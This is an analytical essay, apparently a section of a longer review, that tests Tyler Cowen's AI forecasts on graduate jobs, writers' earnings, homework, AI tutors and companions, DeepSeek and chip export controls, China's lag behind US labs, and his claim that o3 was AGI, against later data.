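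Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates changes it by only a tenth of a point. Frank's benefit records end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn job data in December 2024, so they cover less of the recent widening. Most likely, higher rates and the end of pandemic hiring started the slump and AI has since prolonged it. Nobody has yet established how much of the slump is due to AI.

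Unemployment among new graduates has not surged. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) covers June to August 2026 and finds no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed did not change the result. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's rate for recent graduates was 5.6% early in the year and 5.2% in its latest update, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. But 42.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't usually require a degree. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop is not counted as unemployed, so the unemployment figures are compatible with a loss of entry-level jobs.

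None of this contradicts Cowen's 2023 claim, which was only about mass unemployment. It fits less well with what he has said since leaving Bloomberg. In May 2026 he told a conference in New York that the likely losers were elite professionals such as Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*. So far the payroll records show established workers in exposed occupations keeping their jobs while fewer beginners are being hired. However, established workers who do lose their jobs may suffer more. Goldman found that displaced workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

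### Writers and carpenters

In January 2024, Cowen published a column, twice his usual length, arguing that AI could reduce the earnings and status of "wordcels", internet slang for people who work with words and symbols. He predicted that good writing would not be "as valuable a skill five years from now", because AI could improve almost any text, and that speaking several languages would also become less useful. He posted an extract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *What are the actual dangers of advanced AI?* (2024).

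The five years end in January 2029, so the forecast about writing is not yet due. Freelance markets had already begun moving in the direction he described when he wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research on one online labour platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other researchers found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

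Those freelancers sell text, but Cowen's claim also covers lawyers, managers and scientists who earn more because they write well, and their premium is much harder to observe. Experiments support his reasoning. According to SIEPR, access to ChatGPT saved time for writers of all abilities and improved weaker writers' work. If that happens throughout the economy, good prose will become less scarce and employers will have less reason to pay extra for it. A fair test in 2029 would compare the pay of good and mediocre writers in the same occupation.

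Cowen also wrote that it was "not hard to imagine" a world, less than 20 years away, in which a skilled carpenter has better prospects than an articulate lawyer. That wording isn't strictly a prediction, but if we treat it as a forecast, the deadline is January 2044.

In May 2024 the median US carpenter earned about $59,000 and the median lawyer about $151,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For carpenters' median pay to match lawyers' by 2044, it would have to grow nearly 5% a year faster. However, Cowen wrote of prospects "professional and otherwise", and a young person's prospects could change long before the median salary did.

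Building work does look safer from language models. Frank and colleagues rank construction and extraction as the least exposed of 22 broad occupational groups. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. Goldman's estimate supports Cowen only weakly, because those jobs end when the buildings are finished and the current demand comes from constructing AI's facilities, not from any fall in the value of lawyers.

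On EconTalk Cowen predicted that AI would lead to more lawyers, because governments would need many new laws for it. This can be consistent with the carpenter line, since a profession can grow while its members lose income and standing. He has also acted on his own forecast: by May 2026 he was writing less and had moved two-thirds of his time towards mentoring, public speaking and other work with people.

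### Homework and grades

In September 2023 Cowen wrote about homework in a column that the Taipei Times reprinted. He expected big changes to come slowly, because classroom habits are among the "stickiest of human institutions". He argued that AI-detection software was unreliable and bans were hard to enforce, so an A would come to show that a student was organised enough to use AI consistently and hand the work in. Teachers who wanted to test knowledge would have to do it in person, with classroom exercises or oral exams.

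Students adopted AI quickly. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024. In Britain, the Higher Education Policy Institute found that the share of undergraduates using AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% between its 2024 and 2025 surveys. These figures don't contradict Cowen, who forecast that teaching and assessment would change slowly.

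Some assessment changed quickly too. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that sales of blue books, the paper booklets in which American students write exams by hand, had risen by nearly 50% in a year at the University of Florida and by 80% in two years at the University of California, Berkeley. Cowen's prediction that teachers would return to supervised tests has come true so far, at least on campuses like these. He thought this was more likely in fields such as engineering than in the humanities. The opposite may be true, since blue books are mostly for written answers, but the sales figures don't show who bought them.

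His claim about grades depends on whether good homework still shows that a student has learned something. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group did 17% worse, so a teacher who graded the practice would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

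The trial supports half of Cowen's forecast, that grades for unsupervised work would stop reflecting what students know. It doesn't show that those grades now measure conscientiousness, which would require comparing them with students' work habits as well as with supervised tests. That half is also open to doubt, because a lazy student with a good AI system may need very little organisation to get an A.

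Cowen sounded more radical after he left Bloomberg. In *Everyone's Using AI to Cheat at School. That's a Good Thing* (2025), published in The Free Press, he wrote that teachers should assume that students have "an invisible, very high-quality helper". He expected the practice to spread to virtually everyone. This amounts to calling ordinary homework obsolete as a test of knowledge, but he had already said in 2023 that teachers could not police AI and would have to test knowledge in person. Mainly his advice changed. In 2023 he described how schools would muddle through, and by 2025 he was telling them to stop pretending that students worked without AI.

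In 2026 he proposed a remedy, which was for colleges to lock students in a room for 2% or 3% of their written work and call them in for a chat if the result is much worse than what they usually submit. A student who hands in 200 pieces of work over four years would write four to six of them this way. That is enough to expose a huge gap and perhaps deter cheating, but too little to give a reliable grade. He also wanted students to spend about a third of course time learning to use AI, though he admitted that most faculty don't know how to teach it.

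### Tutors and friends

In *Your child's favorite teacher may soon be a chatbot* (January 2024), Cowen guessed that only a minority, "well below 50%", would want a personal AI tutor. He pointed out that YouTube lectures are free and old textbooks are cheap, yet few people study them for pleasure. He thought AI tutors might replace some teaching but would not significantly increase the total time people spend learning.

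The high figures for AI use in homework don't refute this, because Cowen allowed that people would use such services when their education required it. The British survey shows how hard it is to separate required use from voluntary learning. Students mainly used AI to explain concepts, summarise articles and suggest research ideas, and only 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work. Asking for an explanation the night before a deadline is a kind of tutoring, but the student is doing it to finish an assignment rather than choosing to study.

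*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that about a tenth of messages to the chatbot asked for tutoring or teaching. That figure doesn't show how many students use it this way, or separate coursework from curiosity. Cowen's forecast can't be checked as written because he never said how much use would count as being tutored. If a single question counts, most students have probably passed his threshold, but if only regular voluntary study counts, the share is probably far below half.

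Total learning time may be the wrong measure, since Cowen could be right that AI won't increase it and still miss most of AI's effect. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled trial with 194 Harvard physics students. Each student took one lesson at home with a specially designed AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and typically spent 49 minutes on that lesson, compared with 60 in class.

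The trial covered two lessons, and the researchers assigned the tutor to students who were already good at learning, so it doesn't show how many people would choose to use one. The chatbot's design also matters. In the Turkish trial, a version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm, but students who used it did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

Cowen thought a chatbot that was mainly a child's friend might spread much further than a tutor. The child would talk to it for hours and learn some maths and science in the process. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Common Sense Media, 2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers about AI companions, which it distinguished from homework helpers. Of these teenagers, 72% had tried a companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

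Cowen has been right so far that chatbots could become popular as companions. It is unclear whether companion chatbots are more widely used than tutoring chatbots, because survey questions about the two differ. Companies built most companion apps to entertain, and the apps' popularity is not evidence that children learn science from them.

He ended by asking how comfortable parents would be with these friendships, which turned out to be a good question. Several families sued Character.AI after teenagers who had used its chatbots died by suicide or came to harm. In November 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. Cowen had expected parents to find the friendships "weird" and some to forbid them, but he did not discuss whether the chatbots might be dangerous.

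### Waiting for professors to retire

In his October 2024 column on uneven adoption, Cowen applied his argument about protected institutions to the classroom. He wrote that a tenured professor who refuses to use AI is unlikely to lose his job, so full classroom use "may have to wait for an entire generation to retire". He noted that students, who can fail or drop out, were using AI eagerly, sometimes to cheat and sometimes to learn. He concluded that individuals in universities would adopt AI faster than their institutions accepted it.

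So far, students have taken up AI faster than universities have adapted to it, as Cowen predicted. In a 2025 British survey, 92% of undergraduates used AI in some way, but only 36% said their university had helped them develop AI skills. The forecast was not difficult, since students were already well ahead when he made it.

Some universities have moved faster than an argument based on tenure would suggest. In February 2025 California State University announced that it would provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students, and a few months later Ohio State University said that every undergraduate, beginning with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI in their field. Administrators can buy software and change degree requirements without waiting for anyone to retire. They have much less power over how professors teach, which is where Cowen expected the delay. A professor who received tenure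 at 35 in 2024 could easily teach until the late 2050s, so it is too early to judge Cowen's forecast about full classroom use.

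## 2025: DeepSeek, China and the claim that o3 was AGI

### Cheap training and the chip controls

On 9 January 2025 Bloomberg published Cowen's column *China’s DeepSeek Shows Why Trump’s Trade War Will Be Hard to Win*, about DeepSeek-V3, a language model from a company that had grown out of a Chinese hedge fund. *The Sudden Rise of DeepSeek Shakes the Fundamental Logic of AI Investment* (Liu and Qu, 2025) dates the release of V3 to 26 December 2024 and that of its better-known successor, R1, to 20 January 2025. On 27 January, 18 days after Cowen's column, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%. The loss of almost $600 billion was a record for a listed American company, according to Prospect's *The AI race shows no country can go it alone* (2025).

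After trying V3 for several days, he placed it in the top tier in the Bloomberg column, though below the best American models on sophisticated or difficult questions. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Cowen accepted that these export controls had hampered China's use of the chips and benefited national security, but he thought they had also sped up the development of good AI systems that need such chips less. According to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *What should AI policy learn from DeepSeek?*, he expected cheap training to bring comparable systems within reach of Russia, Iran, Pakistan and others, which "could be more worrying yet". He left open whether the trade-off would be favourable, so this argument gets no verdict.

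The reported training cost was about $5.5 million. DeepSeek calculated it in its technical report by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final training run, as NBC Bay Area pointed out at the time. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments, earlier models and the price of buying the chips. A country starting from nothing would have to pay for most of that, although DeepSeek's published methods would spare it some of the experiments.

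V3 still took relatively little computing power to train, about a sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the computing power needed halved about every eight months, which is close to the long-run rate Epoch's researchers had already estimated for language models. V3 was also the better model (an updated version scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch's index of capabilities), so the real gain was somewhat larger. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* reports that researchers at leading American laboratories found the improvement unsurprising. If they were right, the controls may have added little to a trend already under way everywhere. Cowen partly conceded this when he wrote that cheaper methods were almost certainly coming anyway.

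V3 is also a poor test of what a laboratory can do without American chips, because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia designed that chip for China to comply with the first version of the controls, and Washington banned it in October 2023. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch argued that DeepSeek could not have managed without such chips and others from the black market. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Disruption* (2025) quotes him but disagrees, as it regards the controls as a failure.

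Better support for Cowen's argument came in June 2026, when the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0. Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Within weeks, it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. LongCat shows that a Chinese company can now build a competitive product without Nvidia hardware, though heavy use doesn't prove that the model is among the most capable. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have had much less reason to try building models without Nvidia.

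The controls have also hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The shortage may matter more now. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), explains that companies train AI agents by having them attempt tasks repeatedly in simulated software environments, which takes a lot of computing power even if the original model was cheap.

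Chinese laboratories face other constraints besides chips. Some may have relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American companies have since made distillation harder. A widening gap in 2026 could therefore reflect the chip controls, the crackdown on distillation or both. The controls have probably slowed China's best laboratories but not stopped them from following closely. It is hard to say how large the slowdown is.

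### How far behind is China?

According to Epoch, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 mostly fall within that range. In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the Beijing company's model level with an OpenAI model that was six months older. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

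Other measures show almost no gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was about 3% in October. In a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model scored 1,503 in March and Alibaba's best scored 1,449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On that scale, a 54-point lead means users would prefer the American model's answer about 58% of the time.

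The two sets of results are compatible, because the gap depends on how hard the questions are. In the V4 tests, DeepSeek's model came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, where both scored above 95%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model had appeared to be about two months behind. CAISI, as an American agency, has an interest in finding China behind, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results.

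The same thing happened when the testing company Artificial Analysis made its index harder in late October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version but twelfth on the new one, according to 祁. It was still the best Chinese model, with 47 points, but Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and the next-best American models had 62. (EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a smaller gap of 11 to 12 points.) The difference was starker in hacking. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test run by the American and British governments in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

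Cowen's description of V3 as top tier but weaker on the hardest questions thus still fits China's best models nearly two years later. The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. 祁 cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If all the leading American models sped up that much, a seven-month lag would now represent nearly twice as large a gap in ability as it used to.

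### Russia, Iran and Pakistan

None of the three countries Cowen named has a model at today's frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the first ten places on Artificial Analysis's list. But Cowen was comparing other countries' systems with V3, a 2024 model that is much easier to match, and Russia may have matched it. In November 2025 the state-controlled bank Sberbank released GigaChat 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with about 700 billion parameters and a design close to V3's. It is the kind of "DeepSeek-inspired" offshoot he had in mind, though Russia already had a large software industry and its own language models. Cowen's claim cannot be checked, because he wrote that cheap training "could" bring such systems within reach, and no outcome can contradict that.

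Cowen overlooked that Iran or Pakistan can have a strong AI system without training one, because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot let anyone download their models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A government that wants AI for hacking or surveillance needs enough chips to run a downloaded model, far fewer than it would need to train one. If the danger is that hostile governments get capable AI, the decision of Chinese companies to give their models away matters more than the price of training.

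### The arms race in 2026

After leaving Bloomberg, Cowen returned to the rivalry in "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", which The Free Press published on 15 March 2026. According to the subtitle, governments will be tempted to slow AI down, but America's enemies will not. According to TBPN Digest's summary of the column, *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he also opposed nationalising the laboratories, arguing that private companies had built the strongest models even in China and that governments have a poor record with advanced software.

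This extends the national-security argument he had made against the pause in 2023, but its conclusion is new. In the passage he posted on Marginal Revolution as *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk comes from the government with the most powerful AI, which may become "the bad guy itself". He cited the Vietnam War as an example of what America can do when it acts without constraint. He recommended fast private development, careful military purchasing and some of the anti-war scepticism of the 1960s and 70s. He admitted that these ideas are not entirely consistent.

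His Free Press column and his 2025 column conflict most directly over China. If the danger is an unconstrained America, a Chinese industry a few months behind does some good, and export controls that widen the lead have a drawback that his 2025 column did not consider. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, already under way when he wrote the Free Press column, gives his worry some support. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Free Press column does not count towards his Bloomberg record.

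### "I think it is AGI, seriously"

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, two weeks after Cowen moved to The Free Press. The same day, he wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He invited readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed test scores with "Benchmarks, benchmarks, blah blah blah" and suggested that AGI might be like pornography, in that he knew it when he saw it.

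He gave examples in *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), posted on Marginal Revolution the next day. He had asked o3 why early paintings by the Ukrainian-born artist David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought even human experts would struggle to answer as well, and he had talked to the man at the centre of the Burliuk market. He wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" across a vast range of topics. But he conceded that simple questions could trick it, and said he didn't mind if others refused to call it AGI.

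Answering these questions well takes wide reading and fluent synthesis, which language models do best. The questions also have no answer key, so Cowen had to judge the answers himself. He is unusually well placed to judge essays on economics and art, but his method could not reveal weaknesses on tasks he did not test.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied the next day with *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Much of it is a personal attack, but it makes two good objections. Cowen did not engage with any existing definition of AGI, and he did not explain why o3 qualified when earlier models had not. Marcus also cited a test by Colin Fraser, another sceptic, in which o3 got only about 87% of additions right, while an ordinary calculator gets them all right.

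Marcus's explanation of these errors has held up less well. He wrote that language models regurgitate their training data with minor changes, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's role 19 months later in proving the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) confirmed the result. Marcus could still be right that o3 was not AGI, because its errors in April 2025 count against calling it AGI even if its successors have stopped making them.

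Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a middle position in *On Jagged AGI*, an essay that mentions Cowen's post. In the passage Willison (2025) quotes, Mollick said he did not know whether o3 was AGI, given the trouble with defining the term. He proposed calling it "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superhuman at enough things to change how people work, but so unreliable at others that often only a human expert can tell where to trust it. This describes the evidence better than either Cowen or Marcus does, because it accounts for both the addition errors and the Burliuk answer.

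### Three definitions

Marcus gives the classic definition of AGI as a system that can do anything cognitive that a human can. o3 fails that standard if there is even one ordinary mental task it can't do, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 contains many. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that o3 solved about 3%, while its human testers averaged 60%. The foundation ran o3 at medium effort because it failed to finish most of the puzzles at high effort. o3's score also falls short of a softer version of the definition, which requires only what a typical person can do.

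A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) raised this commercial definition in reply to Cowen. OpenAI was losing money in 2025, so o3 also fails this test, though profit measures a company's business performance more than a model's intelligence.

Cowen did not define AGI, but his examples imply that he meant a system that answers most written questions better than most people, including many experts. There is a good case that o3 meets that standard. Some of its predecessors arguably met it too, which again raises Marcus's question about what was special about 16 April.

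Later models have passed ARC-AGI-2, the test on which o3 did poorly. GPT-5.5 scored 79% in CAISI's trials a year later, under a slightly different scoring method. But two founders of Google DeepMind still place AGI in the future. Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, expected it within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* in the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal (October 2026). Shane Legg, who helped coin the term, gave a 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). By their standards, Cowen was early by at least a year and a half.

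His standard is also awkward for his worries about China, because it implies that Russia, Iran and Pakistan have all had access to AGI since June 2026 at the latest. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, which performs about as well as GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 scores well above o3 on Epoch's index.

### Share prices and social effects

The 16 April post also contained forecasts, which can be scored without deciding whether o3 was AGI. Cowen did not expect share prices to move significantly, because investors already knew that AI was progressing fast. The market fell by about 2% that day and Nvidia by about 7%, but because of tariffs and new limits on sales to China of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with export controls. The next day the S&P 500 barely moved. The forecast was right, but fairly safe, since OpenAI had announced o3 and its test results the previous December. Nvidia's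 crash in January shows that a new model can move the market when it changes investors' view of who will profit.

He also wrote that AGI, "however you define it", is not much of a social event. If o3 was AGI, he has been right so far, since no sudden upheaval followed its release. It is too early to score the forecast under Hassabis's definition of AGI. By calling o3 AGI, Cowen made his own prediction much easier to fulfil, because little else had changed on the day he declared that AGI had arrived.

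His third forecast, that people would take a long time to learn to use AGI properly, has been right so far. Most firms still make little use of much better models. OpenAI replaced o3 with GPT-5 less than four months after releasing it, so people had little time to learn to use o3 itself.

### AGI with half a point of growth

Cowen did not raise his growth estimate when he decided that AGI had arrived. He had given half a percentage point a year in February 2025. In July he said in an interview that AGI was already here and that human bottlenecks would hold the gain to about half a point, according to a summary on TBPN Digest. (The summary says half a point a quarter, which is probably a slip, since that would be four times his usual figure.)

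The two views are consistent if the pace of diffusion limits growth, as Cowen had argued at Bloomberg. In that case, o3 could be as capable as he believed and growth would still hardly change.

Growth may also have been slow because o3 and its contemporaries were not good enough to do most jobs. In a trial published in July 2025, METR followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and found that they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Institutional resistance can't explain this result, because the programmers were free to use the tools. In the same interview Cowen dismissed the trial as too small, and said the one participant with real experience of the AI tool had become faster. That fits his view that people need time to learn, but it is only one person's result. The programmers mostly used Anthropic's models, not o3, so the trial does not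 settle how useful o3 could have been.

Calling o3 AGI also does little to undermine forecasts of explosive growth. Besiroglu's forecast applies once AI can do the vast majority of human tasks, and a model that solves 3% of simple visual puzzles is not close to that. Cowen can keep both of his claims, but only by using "AGI" for something that changes none of his forecasts. Someone who knew only that o3 had been called AGI could have predicted almost nothing about growth, jobs or share prices over the following year. Cowen's argument about diffusion will face a harder test if a system that meets Hassabis's definition arrives and growth still rises by only half a point.
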